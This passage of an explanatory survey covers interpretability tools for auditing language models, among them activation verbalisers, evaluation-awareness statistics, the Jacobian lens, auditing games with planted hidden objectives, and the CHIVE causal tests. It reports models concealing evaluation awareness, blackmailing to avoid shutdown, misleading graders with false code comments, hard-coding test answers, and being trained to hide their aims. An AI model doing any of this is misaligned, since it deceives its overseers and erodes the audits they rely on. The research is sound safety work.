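Before this stage, the researchers train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4. The later training, which penalises the verbaliser for drifting far from its starting point, raises explained variance to between 0.6 and 0.8.

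### Why a false sentence can survive

The loss does not require the description to be true or even readable. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while reconstruction kept improving.

The finished systems write readable text that often contains invented details. One description, generated from a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the input. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were right more often than isolated ones. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

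The reconstruction score covers the whole description, so a false sentence can remain if it does little harm. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. False claims also helped the reconstruction more when they were related to the passage. For example, the name of the wrong chronicle may still help the reconstructor identify the subject as Korean history.

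The researchers also checked whether the two copies were communicating through a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly, which makes a code based on exact wording unlikely. But these tests cannot rule out false statements that work as signals, because a habit such as naming a particular chronicle whenever the text concerns Korean history would survive translation.

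All these error rates concern claims about the input, which anyone can check, but claims about what the model is "thinking" can't be checked the same way. Their style comes partly from the training summaries, for which Opus 4.5 was asked to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, argues that the descriptions therefore partly reflect Opus 4.5's idea of how a model's thoughts would sound. So a phrase that resembles an inner monologue is not evidence that the target model has one.

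### What the evaluation-awareness figures count

Developers test models in simulated situations, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave better there than in real use, and it doesn't always mention its suspicion. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 16% of cases in a test for destructive actions during coding. It reports such signs in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and in under 1% of claude.ai conversations that users had allowed to be used for training. The announcement attributes unspoken evaluation awareness to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their evaluation-awareness experiments only on Opus 4.6.

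Each percentage is a share of transcripts. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description at each one. A language model then graded whether each description referred to a test, and a single positive was enough to mark the whole transcript as aware. If each description has an independent chance $p$ of a false alarm, the chance of wrongly marking a transcript is

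$$1-(1-p)^{50}.$$

A false-alarm rate of 0.35% per description would mark 16% of transcripts, and 0.6% would mark 26%. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them. The agreement is good, but the sample is too small to measure such rare errors. Ruling out a rate of 0.35% with 95% confidence would take about 850 descriptions known to be negative, with no false alarms among them.

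The low figure for real conversations is better evidence, because false alarms would have appeared there too if they were equally common everywhere. But they may be more common on test material. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their main difficulty was separating descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format. The verbaliser is a copy of Claude, so it might identify a benchmark from the contents of an activation even if the target model had not.

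The closest comparison for the two coding figures is real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The method marked 2 of 50 Claude Code transcripts (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. The SWE-bench figure is well above this range, and the 16% figure is just above it.

The meaning of "aware" also varies. The description "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as positive, but a model can recognise a well-known benchmark without suspecting that anyone is checking its conduct. In another test, where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, one description was "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which is much closer to the suspicion that worries developers.

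### Three attempts at corroboration

Nobody can directly observe whether the model represents its situation as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect this and checked whether the readings changed accordingly.

They first compared tests with real use. Awareness readings exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a compound into a message from a chemist who had just made it. Awareness readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the changes were small enough to be noise. Both results are consistent with the claim, but they could also occur if the verbaliser were responding to exam-like text.

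The other manipulation was steering. The researchers computed a direction as the difference between activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and activations on a matched prompt without that statement. Adding this direction raised the awareness readings on all six evaluations tested, and subtracting it lowered them. These opposite effects are evidence against a general disturbance, which would probably have pushed the readings the same way both times. However, the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one that the verbaliser reads. The experiment therefore shows that the verbaliser can detect this direction when it is added, but it is weaker evidence about whether the direction was present in the unsteered runs.

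### What a random direction adds

The evidence is stronger when editing a description changes what the model does. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions did mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at one token and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference gave them a steering direction:

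$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z).$$

Adding this direction at that token made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, and the model still always answered with a number.

The random vector control matters because the behaviour was fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered it, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public interface. Any edit at that token might have seemed to work, but the comparison with a random vector shows that the content of the edit made a difference.

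A random direction is still a weak control, because it is nearly perpendicular to any direction the model uses and may have almost no effect. A stricter control would change an unrelated word in the same description, pass the edited description through the reconstructor and steer with the result at the same strength. If this also produced odd numbers, the effect would not depend on the claim about reward.

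The control also does not carry over to the evaluation-awareness figures. It supports one reading, at one token, in an artificial task about numbers.

### Layer and cost

Each natural language autoencoder reads a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system scoring its answers. A verbaliser trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned this aim, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way up mentioned only specific habits that served it. If a description leaves something out, that is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

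The method needs a lot of compute, which limits how many tokens researchers can read. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 graphics processors, or 576 processor-hours. Training an activation oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 10 processor-hours. The verbaliser writes around 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every position in a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of description.

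Sampling 50 positions reduces this to 25,000 but can miss brief signs. If only 1% of positions carry a readable sign of awareness, a sample of 50 will miss all of them about 60% of the time. In the blackmail test, the model openly mentioned its suspicion more often than the readings detected it. The researchers partly blame sampling, but even readings from tokens next to an open statement did not show awareness. They recommend using the percentages only to compare conditions, because they don't measure how often or how strongly the model suspects a test.

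### Reading words without a verbaliser

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations as single words and do not need a second model to write them. Their method, the Jacobian lens, asks which words an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they measure how a small change in the activation at one token would alter the final activations at that token and later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts:

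$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its typical contribution to the final layer. The model's usual last step then turns this estimate into a ranked list of words.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5.

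Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these word directions matter more than the rest of the activation. They built a separate probe for each intermediate concept and split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part held roughly 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the word directions in later layers. A natural language autoencoder's description can therefore explain 70% of an activation's variance and still miss a small part that largely determines the answer.

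However, a model doesn't always use a word that appears on the list. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared both when it had to name a famous author in that language and when it had to continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the text in Spanish.

The researchers also studied the blackmail test. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings as Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt. Removing the directions for 28 such tokens cut the share of runs in which the model openly called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. These results link the readings to behaviour more directly than the percentages for Opus 4.6 do, although they concern a different model. The comparison is with unaltered runs, so removing 28 unrelated directions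 would help test whether damage to the model alone leads to some blackmail.

The lens lists single tokens, so it can't make up a sentence, but the researcher has to interpret the list. "Fake" appeared in the blackmail test, where Gurnee and colleagues took it as a sign that the model doubted the scenario. It also appeared when Opus 4.6 was about to plant a false bug in some code, where they took it to refer to the model's own deception. Nothing in the list distinguishes these two meanings. The list also covers only concepts that have a single-token name, is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and sometimes makes no sense even in later layers.

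Outside checks are at an early stage. *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic also invited comments from several experts, including the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, while exchanging questions and results with one of the researchers, so it is informed criticism but not a replication.

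### Use in audits and system cards

Anthropic has used descriptions of activations in its audits before release, and some of the findings appear in its system cards, the documents that report a new model's tests. In one example from the Mythos Preview card, a training task forbade macros, but the model used one and added a line to its code claiming that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this line appeared in the descriptions as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's output contained no such reasoning. The false line is visible in the code, but the evidence for the motive comes from the descriptions. The experiment with odd and even numbers tested a similar idea, but only on Opus 4.6.

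The audit of Opus 4.6 provides a better-supported case. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions had mentioned Russian well before that, even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, which they could check for without the verbaliser. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

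Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include awareness readings in future audits. They advise auditors to look for repeated themes, distrust specific details and confirm findings with other methods. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that if developers reward a model for activations that produce harmless descriptions, it may learn to produce such activations without changing its behaviour. The readings would then lose their value for auditing.

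### Testing one reading

If a description at one token suggests that the model believes it is being tested, a researcher could treat this as a hypothesis and proceed as follows.

1. Write down the exact claim, the layer and the tokens to examine, and decide what result would count against it. "The task resembles a benchmark" and "the model suspects a trap" need separate tests.
2. Compare every checkable detail in the description with the input, and discard the details that are false.
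3. Generate several descriptions of the same activation and of its neighbours. Repetition makes a theme more credible but doesn't confirm it.
4. Apply the same reader and grader to real requests that closely resemble the test. Report false alarms per description and per transcript, with the number of each.
5. Give the original text to a language model with no access to the activations. If it makes the same claim, the verbaliser may only be inferring it from the content.
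6. Look for evidence that doesn't depend on the reader, such as the effect of changing one cue in the prompt, a separately trained probe or a search of the training data.
7. Edit the claim in the description and steer with the difference. Compare the behaviour with unsteered runs, with several random directions of equal length and with an edit to an unrelated word, and check that the output stays coherent.

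## Measuring whether a tool helps an investigator

A description of an activation can be accurate and still add nothing to what an investigator could learn from the model's replies. To find out whether a tool is worth having, researchers compare investigators who have it with investigators who don't. The difference in their success rates is called uplift:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{no tool}).$$

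A test of whether a tool helps an investigator needs a task with a known answer, and the investigators with and without the tool should have the same skill, time and number of guesses. The investigator without the tool should also make the best possible use of the model's outputs, as a competent auditor would. If she can send only a few obvious prompts, almost any tool will look useful by comparison.

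Small samples are another problem. An investigator who succeeds in 8 of 16 attempts has a success rate of 50% with a standard error of 12.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is nearly 18 points, so an apparent uplift of 20 points could easily be due to chance.

### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find out what it is. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game built around a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers invented 52 errors that might occur in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They taught the model about all 52 errors, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and found that it also exploited errors it hadn't been trained to exploit. They took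 this as evidence that it was pursuing high scores in general, and trained it never to admit this.

Three of the four teams found the flaw. On the fastest team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which led to the training documents about the 52 errors. Anthropic then ran an ordinary semantic search over the training data with the same sentence and found those documents just as well. The SAE result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that the method can extract knowledge a model is hiding.

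The SAE did have an advantage in another case, in which the model put chocolate in an omelette. A search using the recipe returned only other recipes, but the active SAE features included some about reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they contributed to the model adding chocolate.

The team without access to the training data failed. Comparing it with the other teams can't measure uplift, because there were only four teams, each with different members, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. The game does show how much the result depends on what auditors have besides the tool. Outside the game, the training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains a flaw.

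In 2026 Anthropic used the same game to test natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in text. The auditors did not have the training data, and the human team had failed without it. Auditors with the tool found the hidden motive 12 to 15% of the time, while those without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The tool thus raised the success rate by at least nine percentage points. Auditors who had it still failed at least 85% of the time, and the test covered only one model with one planted motive.

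### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used many target models and a language-model agent as the auditor, so they could repeat each audit from the same starting point. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, depend on the context.

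The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, fine-tuning one version of the model on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour and another on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations that had discovered it. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report on the project's web page that the versions trained on documents did so on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%.

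So they trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method, supervised fine-tuning, trains them on replies from which a language model has removed every admission. The stronger one, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

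The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target in all 13 settings and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and a classifier checked whether any of them was right. The auditor ran 16 times on each model in each setting, for a total of 11,648 runs. The score does not penalise wrong guesses, so it does not measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model.

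The March 2026 web page gives the agent's success rate as about 37% with chat alone and above 50% with the best tools. Sheshadri and colleagues later found that about 11% of the KTO training pairs used a user's message as the reply to imitate, which had taught some models to invent the user's next turn. They corrected the data, retrained those models and reran all the experiments, and the results were similar.

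| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply from a supplied opening, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
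| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools each use a second language model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts, run them all on the target and return the results. None of them reads activations. They may help partly because one call gives the agent far more of the target's output than one chat message does.

Activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, were among the best internal tools. The web page reports that they raised the success rate from 0% to 88% on one model opposed to AI regulation. In the revised paper, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with the oracle. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model with each of two prompt-generating tools, so finding this behaviour did not require access to activations.

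SAEs helped less. The web page presents a case study in which they revealed a hidden behaviour, but its caption and text describe different behaviours. According to the paper, the behaviour was opposition to AI regulation, and the model was the one trained on documents with the milder confession training. Success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 with the SAE. If the SAE made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. This evidence is weaker than the 1.5% suggests, because the researchers could choose their example from 672 combinations of tool and model. They had also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including this one.

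### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Before running the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool alone. They gave its output to a language model and checked whether the output was enough to identify the hidden behaviour, or at least to point towards it. Several tools that did well on these tests helped the agent little or not at all. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never called the plain text completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. With this version, the agent found behaviours in only about 15% of runs where the version with generated prompts reliably exposed them. It also wasted chances to supply the opening of a reply, often by choosing words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

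Other tools drew the agent away from better methods. A model steered towards honesty often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent then investigated those. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. The agent found the model's concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 60 of 64 without it. The summaries did help the agent find another behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them.

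The agent could also have the right evidence without knowing what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still asked general coding questions. A judge who already knows about the cheating can see why those features matter, but an agent has to think of the cheating first. Tests in which the judge knows the answer therefore make a tool look more useful than it is.

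Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable agent might close some of this gap. A developer choosing an audit tool therefore needs uplift measured with an agent similar to the one it will use.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

The main objection to all these results is that researchers planted the behaviours, and planted behaviours may leave clearer traces in a model's activations than behaviours learned in ordinary training.

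The AuditBench results give some support to this, because the difficulty depended heavily on how a behaviour was planted. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder confession training, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with KTO. The five internal tools raised the average on the first group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three to four points on KTO-trained models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar pattern for a tool that analyses how fine-tuning changed the weights. The tool did much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline on those trained on conversations.

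A behaviour that a model shows more often is easier to find by any method, which confounds these comparisons. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also excluded a group of models whose quirk an investigator could often guess from ordinary outputs.

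Activation oracles, steering and two methods that turn activations into words still revealed the quirk much more easily in some cases than in others. Szablewski and colleagues' most realistic way of adding the quirk was to alter part of the data in a model's original preference training, the stage where it learns which of two replies is better. This often made the quirk harder to find than adding it afterwards did. Training a different model on conversations produced by a quirky one usually made the quirk much harder still to find.

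No other ranking of training methods held across quirks, tools and base models, so researchers can't correct a benchmark score by subtracting a fixed amount for artificiality. They can only test each tool on models made in several ways. The models in this study had about a billion parameters, and even the most realistic ones had a quirk that someone chose. The study therefore shows that planted behaviours are an unreliable guide, but not how they compare with natural ones.

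The bias could also run the other way, because AuditBench's hardest models were specially trained to hide what they do, while most odd behaviours in ordinary models arise without such training.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies to real users' prompts, rather than planting it, and then tests what causes it. CHIVE samples 30 replies to each prompt, and a language model flags anything unexpected. An agent then edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, sampling 30 new replies for each edit. A separate judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

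In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effect of each edit as ground truth, not the agent's explanation. They turn the edits into claims that a particular change would alter the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard the claims in between. With 30 replies, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so this removes the claims that sampling noise could most easily mislabel. The false claims are hard to dismiss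 at a glance because each comes from an edit the agent thought worth trying.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that a claim is true. In the tool settings, it can also call a tool five times to read Gemma's activations. It is not allowed to change the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

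| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved predictions on these 1,294 claims, and two tools made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same on a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing two or ten calls instead of five made no real difference, and neither did having another Claude model search overnight for better instructions. These predictors are much stronger than the agent in AuditBench, so a weak investigator is probably not the explanation.

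The tools did change the predictor's answers. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user had not said which streamer. It chose "xqc", copying the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The predictor without any tool noticed that the name appeared only there. Xqc is also a famous streamer, and the natural language autoencoder's descriptions, which were about famous streamers, led the predictor that used them to the wrong conclusion.

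The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated a link between them. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims. Looser hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information. But adding them to the prediction made from the conversation alone improved the score by only 0.001, because the conversation already contained nearly all of that information.

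This also suggests why planted behaviours can be easier to investigate. In a model trained to keep a secret word, the word may show up in the activations although it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator only has to notice that it doesn't belong. The causes that CHIVE finds are already visible in the prompt, so the investigator has to work out which parts of the prompt matter.

### Causal claims in system cards

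Anthropic uses the same kinds of tool in its system cards. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues give two reasons why their test may be unfair to the tools. First, most of the behaviours in the test are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, whereas system cards deal with more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more clearly. Second, system cards often make claims about what a model believed, not about what it would have done under a different prompt, and detecting a belief can be valuable in itself.

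They accept the second reason only in part. Saying that a model "viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it viewed this as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until someone tests them by intervening. They also point out that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with an investigator who reads only the transcript, so readers can't tell what the tool added.

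The researchers tried such a comparison on four published findings from natural language autoencoders, including the Russian replies traced to faulty training data. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five guesses. For every behaviour, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have helped the models. The result still weakens the argument that these tools are valuable mainly for suggesting ideas, at least when someone has already noticed the odd behaviour. CHIVE does not test the different task of scanning thousands of transcripts for behaviour that nobody has noticed.

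### Can interpretability become highly reliable?

Some interpretability researchers doubt that the field will ever provide highly reliable safeguards against systems much more capable than people. The hope was that a deceptive model could fake its answers more easily than its internal computation. The doubters reply that current tools miss part of what is in the activations, that there is no ground truth for measuring progress, and that a model might learn to compute in ways the tools can't read. Showing that a model has no dangerous aim is also harder than finding one it has.

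AuditBench gives a sense of how hard it is for an audit to rule out a hidden flaw. Suppose one model in ten has such a flaw, and an auditor finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to about 4.5%. At the 22.2% success rate for the hardest group of models, the chance falls only to about 8%.

On this view, interpretability is still useful as one safeguard among several. If two checks each miss 20% of problems and their failures are unrelated, only 4% of problems get past both, but the second check adds nothing if it misses the same problems as the first. A tool's contribution therefore depends on whether it catches what other methods miss. On CHIVE's claims, the natural language autoencoder mostly repeated what the conversation already showed, though there may be less overlap with other tools or other kinds of problem.

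In a comment on the forum post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the paper's authors says the result made him think less of the tools, because they could have helped and did not. But he had expected them to help more where behaviour is hard to test. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone only because it recognises an evaluation, and a convincing scenario in which a model could kill a person is very hard to build. Or a model's answers might contain flaws that are too subtle for any human to notice but that the model represents as flaws. CHIVE can't include such cases, because its answers come from changing prompts and observing the model's behaviour.

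The reply is a good reason to keep developing the tools, but it doesn't make their readings more trustworthy. An auditor can't check a reading about behaviour that nobody can test, and has to judge its reliability from cases with known answers. For a claim that a model behaved well because it suspected a test, CHIVE is a closer comparison than a planted secret, because it also concerns whether something in the situation caused the behaviour.

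## Defining planning and testing whether future words can be decoded

Auditors worry most about a model that works towards an unstated goal. Researchers study a small, checkable version of this problem by testing whether a model partway through a sentence is already preparing for a later word.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans only if it meets two conditions, forward planning and backward planning. Suppose the model has read $n$ tokens and its activations represent some word $t$. In forward planning, this representation causes the model to write $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k > 1$. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write words before $t$ that prepare for it. Both conditions are causal, so decoding $t$ from the activations is not enough to show either.

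For example, the conditions exclude a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its output is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but the model only has to add two to the last number, so it needs no representation of later numbers.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't affect the word in between.

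The third example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it has to take account of a word it hasn't written yet. If a representation of "accountant" causes it to write "an", the model meets both conditions.

| Example | Later word is predictable | A representation of it causes the word | The same representation shapes earlier words |
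|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Texas is Austin | Yes | Possibly | No |
| an accountant | Yes | If the model plans | If the model plans |

One objection is that "an accountant" may work like a single long word, so that choosing "an" is just the start of writing it. Hanna and Ameisen reply with another task, in which the number of dogs falls from five to one and the model has to write "there is 1 dog". A model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog left" as a unit. The smaller Qwen3 models they tested often wrote "there are 1 dog", which shows that they could do the subtraction but the result didn't affect the verb before it.

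Other researchers define planning more loosely. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Dong and colleagues, in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), treat it as evidence of planning if a probe can detect features of a future response. Pochinkov (2025) tries to decode a paragraph's topic from the model's activations just before the paragraph begins, and also treats success as a sign of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of the experiments by Dong and colleagues. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for another sentence that introduced an animal. A probe on the prompt's last token was used to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. On Llama-3-8B, it reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in almost every layer, compared with about 0.25 for guessing among four equally common animals. But replacing that token's activations with those from a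 prompt that led to another animal produced the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

The replacement did not change earlier tokens, so the choice of animal may depend on information stored there. Even so, the model made little use of the information the probe had found. There was also little sign of backward planning. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit most animals, so they are weak evidence that the choice of fox influenced the words before it.

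### Information computed for later use

Future words can be decoded in advance even when a model isn't planning. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations. In pre-caching, a model computes something at one token because later tokens will need it, even if it doesn't help predict the next one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, which happens to be useful later as well. In a story about a trial, for example, representing the topic helps predict the next word and also makes "judge" easier to predict twenty words later.

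Training encourages pre-caching through one part of its learning signal. Let $\ell_j$ be the model's error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. The total signal is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j > i$ change what the model computes at one position to reduce its error at a later one. Wu and colleagues trained models without these terms, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the models were.

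The first experiment used a task in which preparing for later outputs helps. The model reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one, but sometimes it has to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten and add the results. A two-layer model can do this well if it computes the function for each number as it arrives. Ordinary training brought the scaled error to between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopic training left it between 0.97 and 1.26, hardly better than always answering zero, which gives an error of 1.26. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

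On ordinary text, myopic training raised the loss only slightly. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design on 64-token passages. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 for a model that could not read earlier tokens. Reading earlier tokens therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93, or 94% as much, with myopic training. The gap between the two kinds of training grew with model size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. But these models had already had ordinary training, so the gap partly reflects how well each one adapted to myopic training.

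Pre-caching is different from backward planning. A representation of "Austin" stored at "Texas" would be pre-caching, not backward planning, because it doesn't help predict the next token, "is". In backward planning, a representation of "accountant" helps the model choose the next token, "an", so even myopic training would reward it. The small gap in GPT-2 is therefore not evidence against backward planning.

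*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, called circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it is useful at one position can also appear at positions where it has no use.

Rofin and colleagues also tested the breadcrumbs explanation on Gemma 2 2B. For each feature in a sparse autoencoder, they compared the effect of deleting it on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead and found that it relied less on features that mainly affected later predictions. They consider this strong evidence that future tokens are readable mostly because of features that serve the next one. But the result is an average over ordinary text, where planning may be rare,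 and it depends on the autoencoder having found the right features.

Rofin and colleagues trained their own myopic models on simple children's stories. These did much worse than ordinary models, with a loss of 3.29 against 2.53. This gap of 0.76 is not comparable with the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, because Rofin and colleagues also stopped later errors from adjusting the weights that prepare earlier tokens for attention to read, which Wu and colleagues allowed.

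### Probing for a rhyme

To look for planning, researchers need a task where an early word restricts a later one but leaves the words in between fairly free. Rhyming couplets meet this requirement. If the first line ends in "fright", the second can end in "night" or "light", and many different phrases can lead up to either word. Ma and Rui used the following procedure.

1. Collect first lines. Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets on varied subjects and deleted the second lines.
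2. Let the model under study complete each couplet, always taking its most probable token, and save the activations. The label for the probe is the rhyme that this model wrote, whatever the original couplet said.
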